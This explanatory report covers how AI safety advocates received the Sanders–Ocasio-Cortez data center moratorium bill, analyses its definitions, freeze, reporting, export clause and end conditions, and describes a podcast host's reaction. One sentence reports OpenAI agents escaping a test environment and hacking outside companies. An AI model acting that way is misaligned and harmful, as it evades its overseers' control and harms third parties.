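# How AI safety advocates received the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium as a pause on AI

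## The idea of pausing AI, and how Sanders came to propose a moratorium

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium is a bill that would stop construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced it on March 25, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers as populists seize on AI*, called it all but certain to fail. It still drew a strong response from AI safety advocates. In this report, the term means people and groups who campaign or argue for action because they think AI poses an "existential risk", which means it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them welcomed the bill as a physical pause on AI development, while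 others thought it was weak or harmful.

### Compute and data centers

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. During training, thousands of specialized chips process enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model needs chips to run whenever someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Researchers also use a good deal of compute to test new methods at a small scale before a big training run.

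The chips sit in data centers, buildings full of servers with their own power supply and cooling. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, described these buildings as the prime infrastructure for training and expanding AI. Much of the improvement in AI models has come from using more compute, so restricting data centers is an obvious way to try to slow AI down.

Political pressure might also work on data centers, because a large one is much harder to move or hide than software or a research idea. The one that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Abilene, Texas, costs $165 billion and will use as much electricity as 750,000 homes, according to Sanders in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. Projects like that need land, permits and a grid connection, which gives local officials a say that they do not have over a training run. Officials have used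 that say, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites a count by the news outlet Heatmap of more than 25 data center projects that developers canceled in one year after local opposition.

Compute governance, the control of AI through chips and data centers, has some weaknesses. Developers can move their projects. After one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north, and OpenAI has announced a very large data center in the United Arab Emirates. A national moratorium would address moves within the country, but not by itself moves abroad. Researchers also keep finding methods that get the same performance from less compute (algorithmic progress), which inspectors can't detect by examining a building.

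### Four things that people call a pause

"Pause" does a lot of work in this debate, and people on both sides slide between at least four meanings of it.

One kind of pause would stop training above a threshold. Developers could keep using their existing models, but nobody could train a system more capable than a named model or with more than a set amount of compute. This directly targets what AI safety advocates fear, which is the next, more powerful system. It is hard to verify because somebody has to know what the chips inside a data center are doing.

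A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) if every other major developer credibly stops too. Protesters marched through San Francisco to call for this promise four days before Sanders announced his bill. The promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree to stop too, so it is easy to make and may never take effect.

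Under an international treaty, governments would agree to ban some kind of AI development everywhere and to check one another's compliance. This is the only one of the four options that fully addresses the question "what about China?", but it would presumably take the longest to arrange.

Another kind of pause is a construction freeze, like the one in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, which stops companies from building and upgrading data centers. Finished data centers keep running, and a freeze on its own doesn't limit what developers train in them. A company could legally start its largest training run ever the day after the freeze began.

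A construction freeze and a training stop have nearly opposite effects. If training stopped but building did not, companies could spend the pause putting up data centers and have a great deal of unused compute when it ended. Advocates and critics call this stockpile an overhang, and worry about a sudden jump in capabilities when somebody uses it. Under a construction freeze, training continues but the stockpile stops growing. Someone could sensibly want both policies, but an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other, and a good part of the quarrel over the moratorium comes from treating it as though it were.

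### The 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement

The best-known demand for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March 22, 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories added that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

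The 2023 letter proposed a short stop to training, but it also addressed compute. It quoted a statement by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and replied that the point had come. It also called for regulators to track large pools of computing power. A freeze on data center construction is roughly a blunt limit on the growth of compute, so the moratorium is closer to the tradition of the 2023 letter than its origins among environmental groups suggest.

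No pause followed. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, and a year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, described headlines around the world and a global debate, but OpenAI and its competitors went on to train many systems stronger than GPT-4. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the letter as something like a failed prediction, because three years later humans are still around and American unemployment is 4.3%. That seems like a bad test, since the signatories had not predicted extinction by 2026. They had asked whether anyone should risk losing control, and complained that the labs could not understand or predict what they were building.

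The idea of a pause returned inside the AI companies only after Sanders had announced his bill. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

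The other relevant demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task) until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind the methods of modern AI, signed it. Hardin (2026) noted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

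The prohibition in this statement would end not after six months but when scientists know enough and the public wants it to, which could take decades or never happen. The statement has no named model as a threshold and nothing about who would enforce it. In a comment quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a mild reading of a text that uses the word "prohibition", but it fits the two conditions, because anyone who could make the case for safety and persuade the public would be allowed to build.

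The statement gathered almost 65,000 signatures in its first month, according to the Future of Life Institute, and has gathered more since, though the institute's pages give conflicting totals of 71,390 and 134,015. No prohibition had become law by the time Sanders announced his moratorium. Washington came closest to one in September 2026, when Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

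### From water bills to survival

The demand for a data center moratorium came separately, from the environmental organization Food & Water Watch. On October 23, 2025, one day after the superintelligence statement, the group called for a national halt to the approval and construction of large new data centers because of their water and energy use. *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) includes an estimate that data centers for AI could need 720 billion gallons of cooling water a year by 2028, as much as 18.5 million households use. The group's director, Wenonah Hauter, spoke of an "existential threat", by which she meant a threat to towns without water and power to spare.

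In December more than 230 groups joined in a letter to Congress, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). They listed electricity, water, climate change, rising utility bills and job losses, and had nothing on loss of control. Their demand was not even specific to AI, since they also blamed cryptocurrency for the boom, and one of the signatories was the National Coalition Against Cryptomining. (The water argument is the weakest part of this. Understanding AI points out that data centers use little water next to factories, farms or leisure, while the complaint about electricity is sound.)

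Sanders had been talking about humans losing control of AI for months before he took up the environmental groups' demand. In the summer of 2025 he told an interviewer, in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, that very knowledgeable people feared this would happen, and that it was not science fiction. But he said the most important issue was whether workers or the people at the top would benefit from AI. In October he released a report that found AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years.

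Sanders's Guardian article of December 2, 2025, raised all the concerns behind the later bill but did not propose a moratorium. He wrote of a very real fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, and cited a recent public discussion with Hinton. He also wrote about jobs and the environment, including the electricity and water that data centers consume.

Two weeks later, on December 16, Sanders posted a video calling for a halt to data center construction. Davidson reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. According to Common Dreams, Sanders cited the motives of the billionaires behind AI, job losses, and children turning to chatbots for emotional support. He wanted to give democracy "a chance to catch up". Davidson also lists employment and children's development among Sanders's reasons, and neither account mentions AI escaping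 control.

In a television interview on December 28, Sanders said, citing Hinton, that the fear of AI running the world was no longer so outrageous, according to Fox News's *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world*. In the same interview he argued for a moratorium, but on the grounds of jobs, asking what people would do without them. He said a moratorium would "probably" be one way to slow things down.

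In February 2026, Sanders went to California to meet AI leaders. His planned questions included whether AI posed an existential threat to the human species and how countries could work together to prevent it, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*. He would not name the executives he met. That winter or spring, he also appeared in a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI systems can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives this as an example of AI safety advocates' new effort to reach the public.

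Sanders called for the moratorium in December, and while he was still in California, VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026) reported that he would introduce a bill for it on his return. These dates do not support the idea that researchers talked him into a pause, though the researchers may have changed the reasons he gave for it.

Sanders's reasons had hardly changed by the end of the trip. At Stanford University on February 20, Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'*, he repeated his call for a moratorium to "slow down the revolution and protect workers". Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, who shared the stage, did not want a moratorium and preferred to steer the growth of data centers toward renewable energy and efficient use of water. On the morning of February 23, Soave (2026), in *Weekend With Bernie*, contrasted Sanders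 with the people who fear extinction and concluded that he was mostly worried about rich investors making a lot of money. This was an unkind but roughly accurate description of what Sanders had said at Stanford.

It went out of date the same day, when Sanders put out a statement supporting the data center moratorium that the mayor of Denver had just announced for the city. He wrote that the local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, but he also argued that AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes him as saying that a number of very knowledgeable experts feared that AI "could soon become smarter than humans and escape human control", with potentially cataclysmic outcomes. This seems to be the first time he offered loss of control as a reason for the moratorium itself. He listed it third, after electricity and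 jobs, and attributed it to experts.

In a March video announcing the coming bill, Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes humanity out. He also read aloud from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, including its call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. He said there had been no pause, so the country needed a moratorium on data centers. The signatories had meant a moratorium on training, and Sanders did not explain why he was calling for one on data center construction instead.

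## What the bill would stop, what it would leave running, and when it would end

In his March video, Sanders moved from a letter about AI training to a demand about data centers, and his bill makes the same shift. Most of the reasons in the bill are about what AI might do to people, while its orders are about construction, reporting and exported hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, is only a few pages long, so this section can go through all of it and ask whether each part would pause AI.

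### The findings

American bills often begin with findings, the sponsors' reasons why Congress should act. Findings can help a court interpret a law, but they impose no legal duties. The findings of S. 4214 are two lists, mostly of remarks by technology executives and scientists.

One list has ten entries on the "catastrophic consequences" of unchecked AI, and more than half of them are about work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expects it to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the country. There is an entry on surveillance, and one on a data center in Louisiana that Mark Zuckerberg is building and that the sponsors describe as the size of Manhattan. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" comes ninth. It is the only entry plainly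 about extinction, although Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" presumably counts for something. (The sponsors also give the net worth of five billionaires, which suggests whom they saw as the opponent.)

The other list is much closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates. It opens with the claim that experts and the heads of the big AI companies have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses" in AI development to keep humanity safe. Its six entries include the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement. The list also includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei, who said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did.

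These entries support the bill less than the heading suggests. Hassabis and Amodei described something like the conditional pause, in which each developer stops only if the others do, but the freeze in S. 4214 would start the day it became law, regardless of what others did. Sam Altman's entry is a 2023 passage that favors coordination among developers and a global regulatory framework but does not propose a pause. The sponsors end their quotation from the 2023 letter before the signatories explain that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. None of the six entries mentions data centers. Those who wanted to pause or slow something were talking about AI development, and the sponsors do not explain why that supports a pause on data center construction.

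### Which data centers would count

The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" takes in all the buildings, equipment and other fixed items, such as server racks, on a single site or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites. One entity, or several under common control, must own or operate them. The site must then pass at least one of two tests:

- **Use.** The site is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
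- **Hardware.** The site's maximum rated power capacity or total peak load is more than 20 megawatts. It must also have either the equipment to deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of computers), or a cooling system that pipes liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in it.

Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 or 17,000 American households. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, wrote that a typical AI data center consumes as much as 100,000 households, so a site about a sixth of that size could still exceed the threshold. The common-control rule stops a company from dividing a campus among its subsidiaries to keep each part under 20 megawatts. The definition also covers sites with one occupant or many, so it includes what Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026),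 in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, call colocation centers, where smaller organizations rent space or equipment from the owner.

A hypothetical 500-megawatt campus where a frontier lab trains its models would meet both tests in the bill's definition. Any sensible reading of "at scale" would include it, and it would need dense racks or liquid cooling, most likely both. So the bill covers the data centers that matter most to AI safety advocates.

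A 25-megawatt cloud facility that pipes liquid to its servers also qualifies because of its power and cooling, even if it runs only payroll systems and video calls. The power threshold counts the whole site's electricity. Lawson and colleagues estimate that computing equipment directly accounts for only about half of a data center's demand, with cooling taking most of the rest, so this facility might have 12 or 13 megawatts of computers. A similar facility drawing 19 megawatts would fail the hardware test, as would a 25-megawatt facility that cooled its rooms with chilled air and kept every rack below 20 kilowatts.

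The drafters presumably wanted a test that an inspector could apply by looking at the wiring and pipes, without knowing what software was running. That is reasonable, but it extends the freeze beyond AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium could mean "rationing access to digital services" (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). An industry group would say that about almost any moratorium, but the complaint has some basis here because under this definition an ordinary cloud company could be barred from expanding.

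A small university cluster is the hard case. Suppose it draws half a megawatt and has a few racks at 40 kilowatts each, which researchers use to train modest models. It is far below 20 megawatts, so everything depends on whether it develops or operates AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define those words, sets no minimum size for the use test, and doesn't direct any agency to write one. Most people would probably say that the cluster is not at scale. They might be less sure if the university also used it to run a chatbot for 50,000 students. (There is also an odd literal reading in which the entire campus, dormitories included, is one site with one owner, and some large universities do draw more than 20 megawatts. Presumably no court would adopt it.)

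### What would have to stop

From the date of enactment, construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" makes this much stricter than a ban on new projects, because a company with permits, a grid connection and a partly finished building would also have to stop work. The bill has no exception for projects already under way, or for hospitals, government agencies or the military. Meta would have to stop work on the Louisiana data center mentioned in the bill's findings if it was still unfinished at enactment.

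Many large campuses open in stages. Because the bill restricts only construction and upgrading, a developer with three finished buildings and five unfinished ones could keep running the three but would have to stop work on the five.

How much the bill would restrict finished buildings depends on the word "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined and the sponsors did not explain. It is probably the most important word in the bill for anyone who wants it to work as a pause on AI. Adding a hall full of servers is surely an upgrade, and replacing a failed chip with an identical one is surely a repair. But companies also routinely replace old chips with newer ones, which can greatly increase a building's computing power without changing its walls or its electricity supply. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so the natural reading is that installing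 a new generation of chips would count as an upgrade. If so, the bill comes close to capping the compute of every AI data center in the country. If a court took the narrower view that upgrading means building work, companies could go on increasing their compute for years inside their existing data centers.

### What would go on

The bill does not limit training runs, research into better methods, the release of new models, or how many people use them. The freeze itself would not require the government to approve AI products before release, because that rule is among those a later law would have to contain.

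Developers could also move existing compute around. A lab could switch chips from serving customers to training, or rent more capacity from a cloud company. The owner of an ordinary data center could turn it over to AI work, and this would seem to be legal as long as nobody built or upgraded anything.

Much of the preparation for new data centers could also continue. A company could buy land, sign contracts for electricity and order chips to keep in a warehouse. It could probably also pay for a power plant elsewhere on the grid, since the definition covers only what is on the site or connected sites. A power plant on the data center's own grounds would arguably be part of the data center, and so frozen. Lawson and colleagues point out that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than the data centers that depend on it. If the freeze lasted a few years, companies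 could finish the slowest part of the work during it and build quickly once it ended, so even a construction freeze could leave some overhang.

The freeze would still stop a great deal. Lawson and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Energy in which data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and would use between 521 and 843 by 2030. Some analysts think that projections of this kind are too high, and the study is about data centers in general. Even so, most of the computing capacity that companies expect to have in 2030 is probably not in place yet, and the freeze would apply to whatever they had not finished. Without it they would train their next models with much more compute, so AI development would very likely go more slowly than it otherwise would have. (How much more slowly is a harder question, and one of the written objections to the bill turns on it.)

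### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The secretary of energy would have to publish a report every three months with details of each AI data center. It would have eleven kinds of information:

- how the owners finance the site, and their agreements about land, utilities and government bodies;
- energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, and noise;
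- wages and benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs;
- a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies.

These reports would be useful because, as Lawson and colleagues note, nobody has comprehensive statistics on how much power data centers consume. It is unclear how the certification would work for a site that has already taken one of the tax breaks some states give data centers, since the bill has no provision for that case.

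The reports would be nearly useless for monitoring AI development, though. Nobody would have to report how many chips a data center had, what its owner was training, how much compute the training used, or how the resulting model did in safety tests. A reader could estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use, but could not tell whether the site was training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. The reporting requirements would suit an environmental regulator or a labor inspector, and they fit the moratorium's origins in Food & Water Watch's campaign much better than they fit the 2023 letter.

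The department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and conduct inspections, but only to gather information about the freeze and for the reports. AI safety advocates might still see some value in this, because any future ban on large training runs would need inspectors with a right to enter data centers. This bill would create some, though they would have no mandate to ask about training.

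The bill specifies no penalties, such as fines or prison terms, for developers that keep building, and it gives no agency the job of shutting down their sites. The closest it comes to a sanction is letting the Energy Department make "future permitting" conditional on compliance. It's not obvious which permits the department could withhold, since local governments issue many of the permits a data center needs and states do most of the regulation of electric utilities. The government could presumably ask a court for an injunction. Large public companies would mostly obey a federal ban anyway, because their banks and insurers would insist on it. But a lot of money would depend on what counts as an upgrade, and a company that chose the interpretation that favored it would not know what penalty it faced and might well conclude that the risk was small.

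### When the freeze would end

The moratorium has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that "ensure" a list of outcomes, and one of those laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium is over.

Under the safety outcome, one of three groups, the federal government would review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they were safe and effective and did not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity". That last phrase is the only one in the conditions that addresses existential risk. Many AI safety advocates would like approval to come earlier, since a lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

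To meet the economic requirements, the law would have to ensure that workers benefit from AI and robotics along with the owners of the big technology companies. It would need policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the companies' wealth with the American people.

The remaining group is five rules for any AI data center that a company builds or upgrades after the freeze:

- It does not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills.
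- It does not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
- It gets no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation.
- It creates union jobs with strong labor standards, such as prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships.

Congress would have to meet all of these conditions to end the moratorium. The Washington Examiner reported that passing a federal regulation on electricity prices would lift it, but such a law would cover only one of the five rules in one of the three groups, so the freeze would continue. Lawson and colleagues count at least a dozen bills in Congress meant to make data centers pay the full cost of their power or to keep that cost off other customers' bills, and a House committee approved one in July 2026.

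A freeze that ended only when Congress had done all this could last a very long time. "Ensure" is a strong word, and nobody knows how to ensure that AI displaces no workers. But the conditions are weaker than they look, because no Congress can bind a later one. If a future majority wanted to end the freeze without any safeguards, it could pass a one-sentence repeal, and the list in S. 4214 would be no obstacle. Oddly, a Congress that passed every safeguard and forgot to add the sentence about termination would leave the freeze in force. So in practice the moratorium would last until Congress chose to end it, and the list is the sponsors' opening position on what they would want in return. (Whether it is a good list is a separate dispute, which another of the written objections takes up.)

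Other pauses have had clearer limits. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for at least six months. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium, pausing environmental permits for up to a year, according to Lawson and colleagues. In August, the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the data centers waiting for a grid connection. Sanders's proposal is more like the superintelligence statement, which also depended on conditions that might take decades to meet. The conditions are very different, though, because S. 4214 does not require scientists to agree on anything, whereas the statement's signatories wanted them to agree that superintelligence was safe.

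### The export clause

The bill would also restrict exports from the day it becomes law. The secretary of commerce would have to prohibit companies from sending "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the American freeze, or to anyone in such a country. The term covers semiconductors and every product that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and storage systems, but the ban applies only to hardware for use in an AI data center or in training or running AI models at scale. The ban also covers reexports, in which a buyer ships the hardware on to another country, and transfers within a foreign country.

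The export clause addresses the worry that developers would build abroad. The construction freeze presumably applies only on American soil, so it would not cover OpenAI's planned data center in the United Arab Emirates, but the clause might block the hardware that the center would need. Whether the clause would work and how it would affect American allies are questions for the debate over export controls.

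The bill has no provision for ending the export ban. A law that ended the moratorium would end only the construction freeze, and the export ban would continue for every country that still lacked comparable laws. VTDigger (2026) described the ban as lasting until "said protections are put in place", which is right only if it means protections in the buying country. The quarterly reports would also continue after the freeze. The export clause is drafted a bit carelessly, since it uses the term AI data center, which the bill defines only for the part on construction. A court would very likely apply that definition to the export clause too.

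### The versions of the bill

The sponsors made no substantive changes to the bill between draft and introduction. A draft from the U.S. Senate's legislative lawyers is time-stamped 6:11 p.m. on March 24, the evening before the announcement. The version Sanders introduced the next day adds a missing space in "more than 1,000" and fills in the committee's name, Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both versions leave the same terms undefined, set no penalty and place no limit on training.

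Ocasio-Cortez introduced her version, H.R. 9442, in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 24, 2026, three months after the Senate bill, S. 4214. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to Foreign Affairs, presumably because of the export clause. The text her office posted has the same provisions and findings as S. 4214. Even the estimate of Musk's fortune "as of the date of introduction" is the same in both bills, at $826.6 billion. The House text still doesn't define "upgrading" or "at scale", and it has no changes that address the objections AI safety advocates had raised by then.

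The sponsors' own summary, *Section by Section* (2026), did differ from the bill. It describes the freeze as covering "all new AI data center projects", so a reader could easily miss that companies would also have to stop upgrading their existing data centers. Its hardware test refers to "high-performance" racks without giving a number. Its export ban covers "advanced AI chips and computing hardware", which sounds narrower than the bill's ban on every product with a circuit in it. It gives the ban's purpose as promoting "global AI safety coordination" by requiring other countries to protect humanity from "existential risks". Neither of those quoted phrases is in the bill. Some people probably knew the bill only through this summary, which the Washington Examiner quoted as the "legislative text". They would have thought the bill was more lenient on existing data centers and more concerned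 with existential risk than it is.

### The sponsors' description of the bill as a pause

AI safety advocates who took the moratorium for a pause on AI had reason to do so. The March 25 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins by calling the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

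The press release describes what the bill would do in almost the same words that the sponsors use in the findings for what experts and executives had asked for, "reasonable pauses to the development of artificial intelligence." But a bill that carried out those requests would have stopped large training runs or banned superintelligence, and left data center construction alone.

Further down, the press release makes a more accurate claim, that the bill would "slow down the development of AI" so that democracy could keep up with it. Sanders had talked about slowing AI development since December, when he said "we need to slow it down" in a video quoted in Futurism's *If We Don't Get It*. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported in March that his aim was to slow AI's advance. At the press conference, according to VTDigger, he argued that a moratorium would give people time, first of all "to understand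 the risks". That argument requires AI to advance slowly enough for Congress to pass laws before the dangers arrive, but not to stop advancing. Whether a construction freeze would slow it enough depends on how much progress developers can make with the chips they already have.

The least defensible claim in the press release from Sanders's office is that the bill's export ban would "stop a global race", including the race to be first to build "an AI that destroys the planet". At most, the ban would deny other countries American hardware, so a country that made its own chips or had already bought enough could keep developing AI.

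Elsewhere people mostly described the bill as a pause on data centers. Daly's report for the Associated Press, published the same day, described a bill to pause new data centers until there were safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders wrote on X that he was introducing "a moratorium on new data centers until we protect working people", and did not mention humanity's survival there. Lawson and colleagues at the Congressional Research Service call both bills a nationwide moratorium on data center construction, and name only the condition on electricity costs.

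The sponsors' language had also changed by the summer. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as "a temporary prohibition on the construction of new data centers" and on the expansion of existing ones. It no longer mentions a pause in AI development. In its list of what safe AI must not threaten, "long-term economic and social stability" replaces "the future of humanity", which is still in the bill. Ocasio-Cortez repeated her statement from March about the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but the harms she listed just before it were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, so she does not seem to have meant "existential" in the way AI safety advocates do.

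Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat and a House cosponsor, went further in July. In the Office of Rep. Terri Sewell's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), she said "I am not anti-AI" and that she wanted America to lead the world in AI innovation. She supported the bill because of water, energy and the burden on communities in her district. Sewell correctly read the bill as a limit on data centers, though her views would seem strange to someone who saw it as a pause on AI. Nothing in it would forbid an American company to build the most powerful AI in the world if the company could do so in the buildings it already had.

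## Doom Debates: Liron Shapira's reaction to the bill and to Sanders

Liron Shapira began reacting to the bill while its sponsors were still announcing it. He hosts Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show about whether AI will wipe out humanity, and he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that it will. Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* introduces him as a startup founder and software engineer who has been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky for 20 years. Yudkowsky co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

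Doom Debates has run since 2024. According to its *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, the show lowers "P(Doom)", the probability of catastrophe, by making it common knowledge that experts, leaders and famous people of every kind take superintelligence seriously as an urgent risk. By that standard, a senator who talks about human extinction is already helping, whatever he proposes to do about it. I think that explains much of the show's warmth toward Sanders.

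### The Doom Train

Shapira pictures the argument for AI catastrophe as a train line. In Shapira's *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a conversation with the hosts of another podcast, he explained that each stop is an objection, and that people get off at the one that convinces them. Anyone who has no objection left arrives at the last station, where P(Doom) is high. The main stops are:

- Superintelligence may be very far away. Shapira puts the economist Robin Hanson here, because Hanson has seen many AI booms fizzle and can imagine another hundred years without it.
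- There may not be much room above human intelligence. Shapira thinks there is a great deal of room above Einstein.
- Very smart AIs may simply become moral. The opposing view is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal.
- AIs may have no reason to seek power. The opposing view is "instrumental convergence", the idea that money, computers and control help with nearly any goal, so a capable AI would tend to go after them.
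- Controlling such AIs may be hard, but people will work on it and succeed, as they have with other technologies. Shapira associates this stop with the AI scientist Yann LeCun.

He admits that it is more of a lattice than a line, and with newcomers he lets them raise their objections in any order.

None of the stops is about policy, so somebody could accept the whole argument for doom without knowing what to do about it, and somebody else could support a data center moratorium without accepting any of the argument. But Shapira's own estimates give him a strong reason to care about pauses. In the same conversation he said that his 50% chance of doom by 2040 would rise to about 75% if he knew that superintelligence was coming. If we assume that there is no doom without superintelligence, those figures imply about two chances in three that somebody builds it. The remaining third, in which nobody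 does, makes up most of his chance of avoiding doom, and only about 17% is left for the case in which people build it and survive. He said much the same himself when he described the good half of his forecast as mostly worlds where people pause AI or don't get to superintelligence for some other reason.

### Three minutes of the press conference

On March 25, about 80 minutes into Shapira's live broadcast, published as *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*, his producer, Ori Nagel, suggested looking in on the press conference. Shapira was reluctant to turn the show into a viewing party, but he agreed to watch for 20 seconds after Nagel said, "They're actually calling for a pause on AI."

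They watched about three minutes of the video. Sanders mentioned "our very survival as human beings" once, in a list that also included the economy and the environment. He repeated Hassabis's prediction that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and said that four companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026. He then cited a poll in which 56% of voters feared that they or a family member would lose a job within a year. Nagel stopped the video as Sanders was turning to the billionaires. By then Sanders had not explained the freeze, the export ban or the conditions for ending the moratorium, so the two of them went on to discuss Sanders and the general idea of a moratorium, and hardly discussed the bill itself.

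Partway through, Shapira cited a comment by Yudkowsky that the sponsors were acting like sane, normal people, then said of Sanders, "I mean, he's being sane." Afterward he called the event "really cool" and said that it would have been unthinkable a couple of years earlier. He said Sanders had "correctly put his finger on part of the issue." Nagel gave Sanders credit for meeting actual experts, such as Hinton and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Shapira agreed, though he thought this was a low bar.

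Shapira also had what he called nitpicks. He said the moratorium was "not quite part of a coherent strategy" and that he would rather "make a treaty where nobody builds data centers". If only one place stops building, he said, people end up arguing about whether a data center will drain that place's water or make it more unequal. He found the water argument misguided. On inequality, he suspected that a data center does the people around it more good than harm.

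This would be a good objection to a moratorium in one city, but it is weaker against a bill that would stop construction throughout the United States and withhold American hardware from countries without comparable laws. Shapira did not mention the export clause and may not have known about it. Part of his objection still holds, because the clause would not commit other governments to stop building, whereas a treaty would. But the treaty he described that day would have frozen construction worldwide and, like the bill, left training unrestricted. At this point he disagreed with Sanders about where the freeze should apply and what it was for, but not yet about what to freeze.

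Nagel thought the plan was coherent on Sanders's own terms, since it was "basically to protect local jobs". People worried about extinction could "hop on board a little bit", Nagel said, but the proposal was "pretty divergent" from one that would address Shapira's concerns. Shapira said "Yeah" and went back to his viewers' comments. Within about seven minutes of introducing the moratorium as a pause on AI, Nagel, the show's producer, had decided that it was mostly something else. That was a fair conclusion from the part of the speech they had seen, and it also fits the bill's findings.

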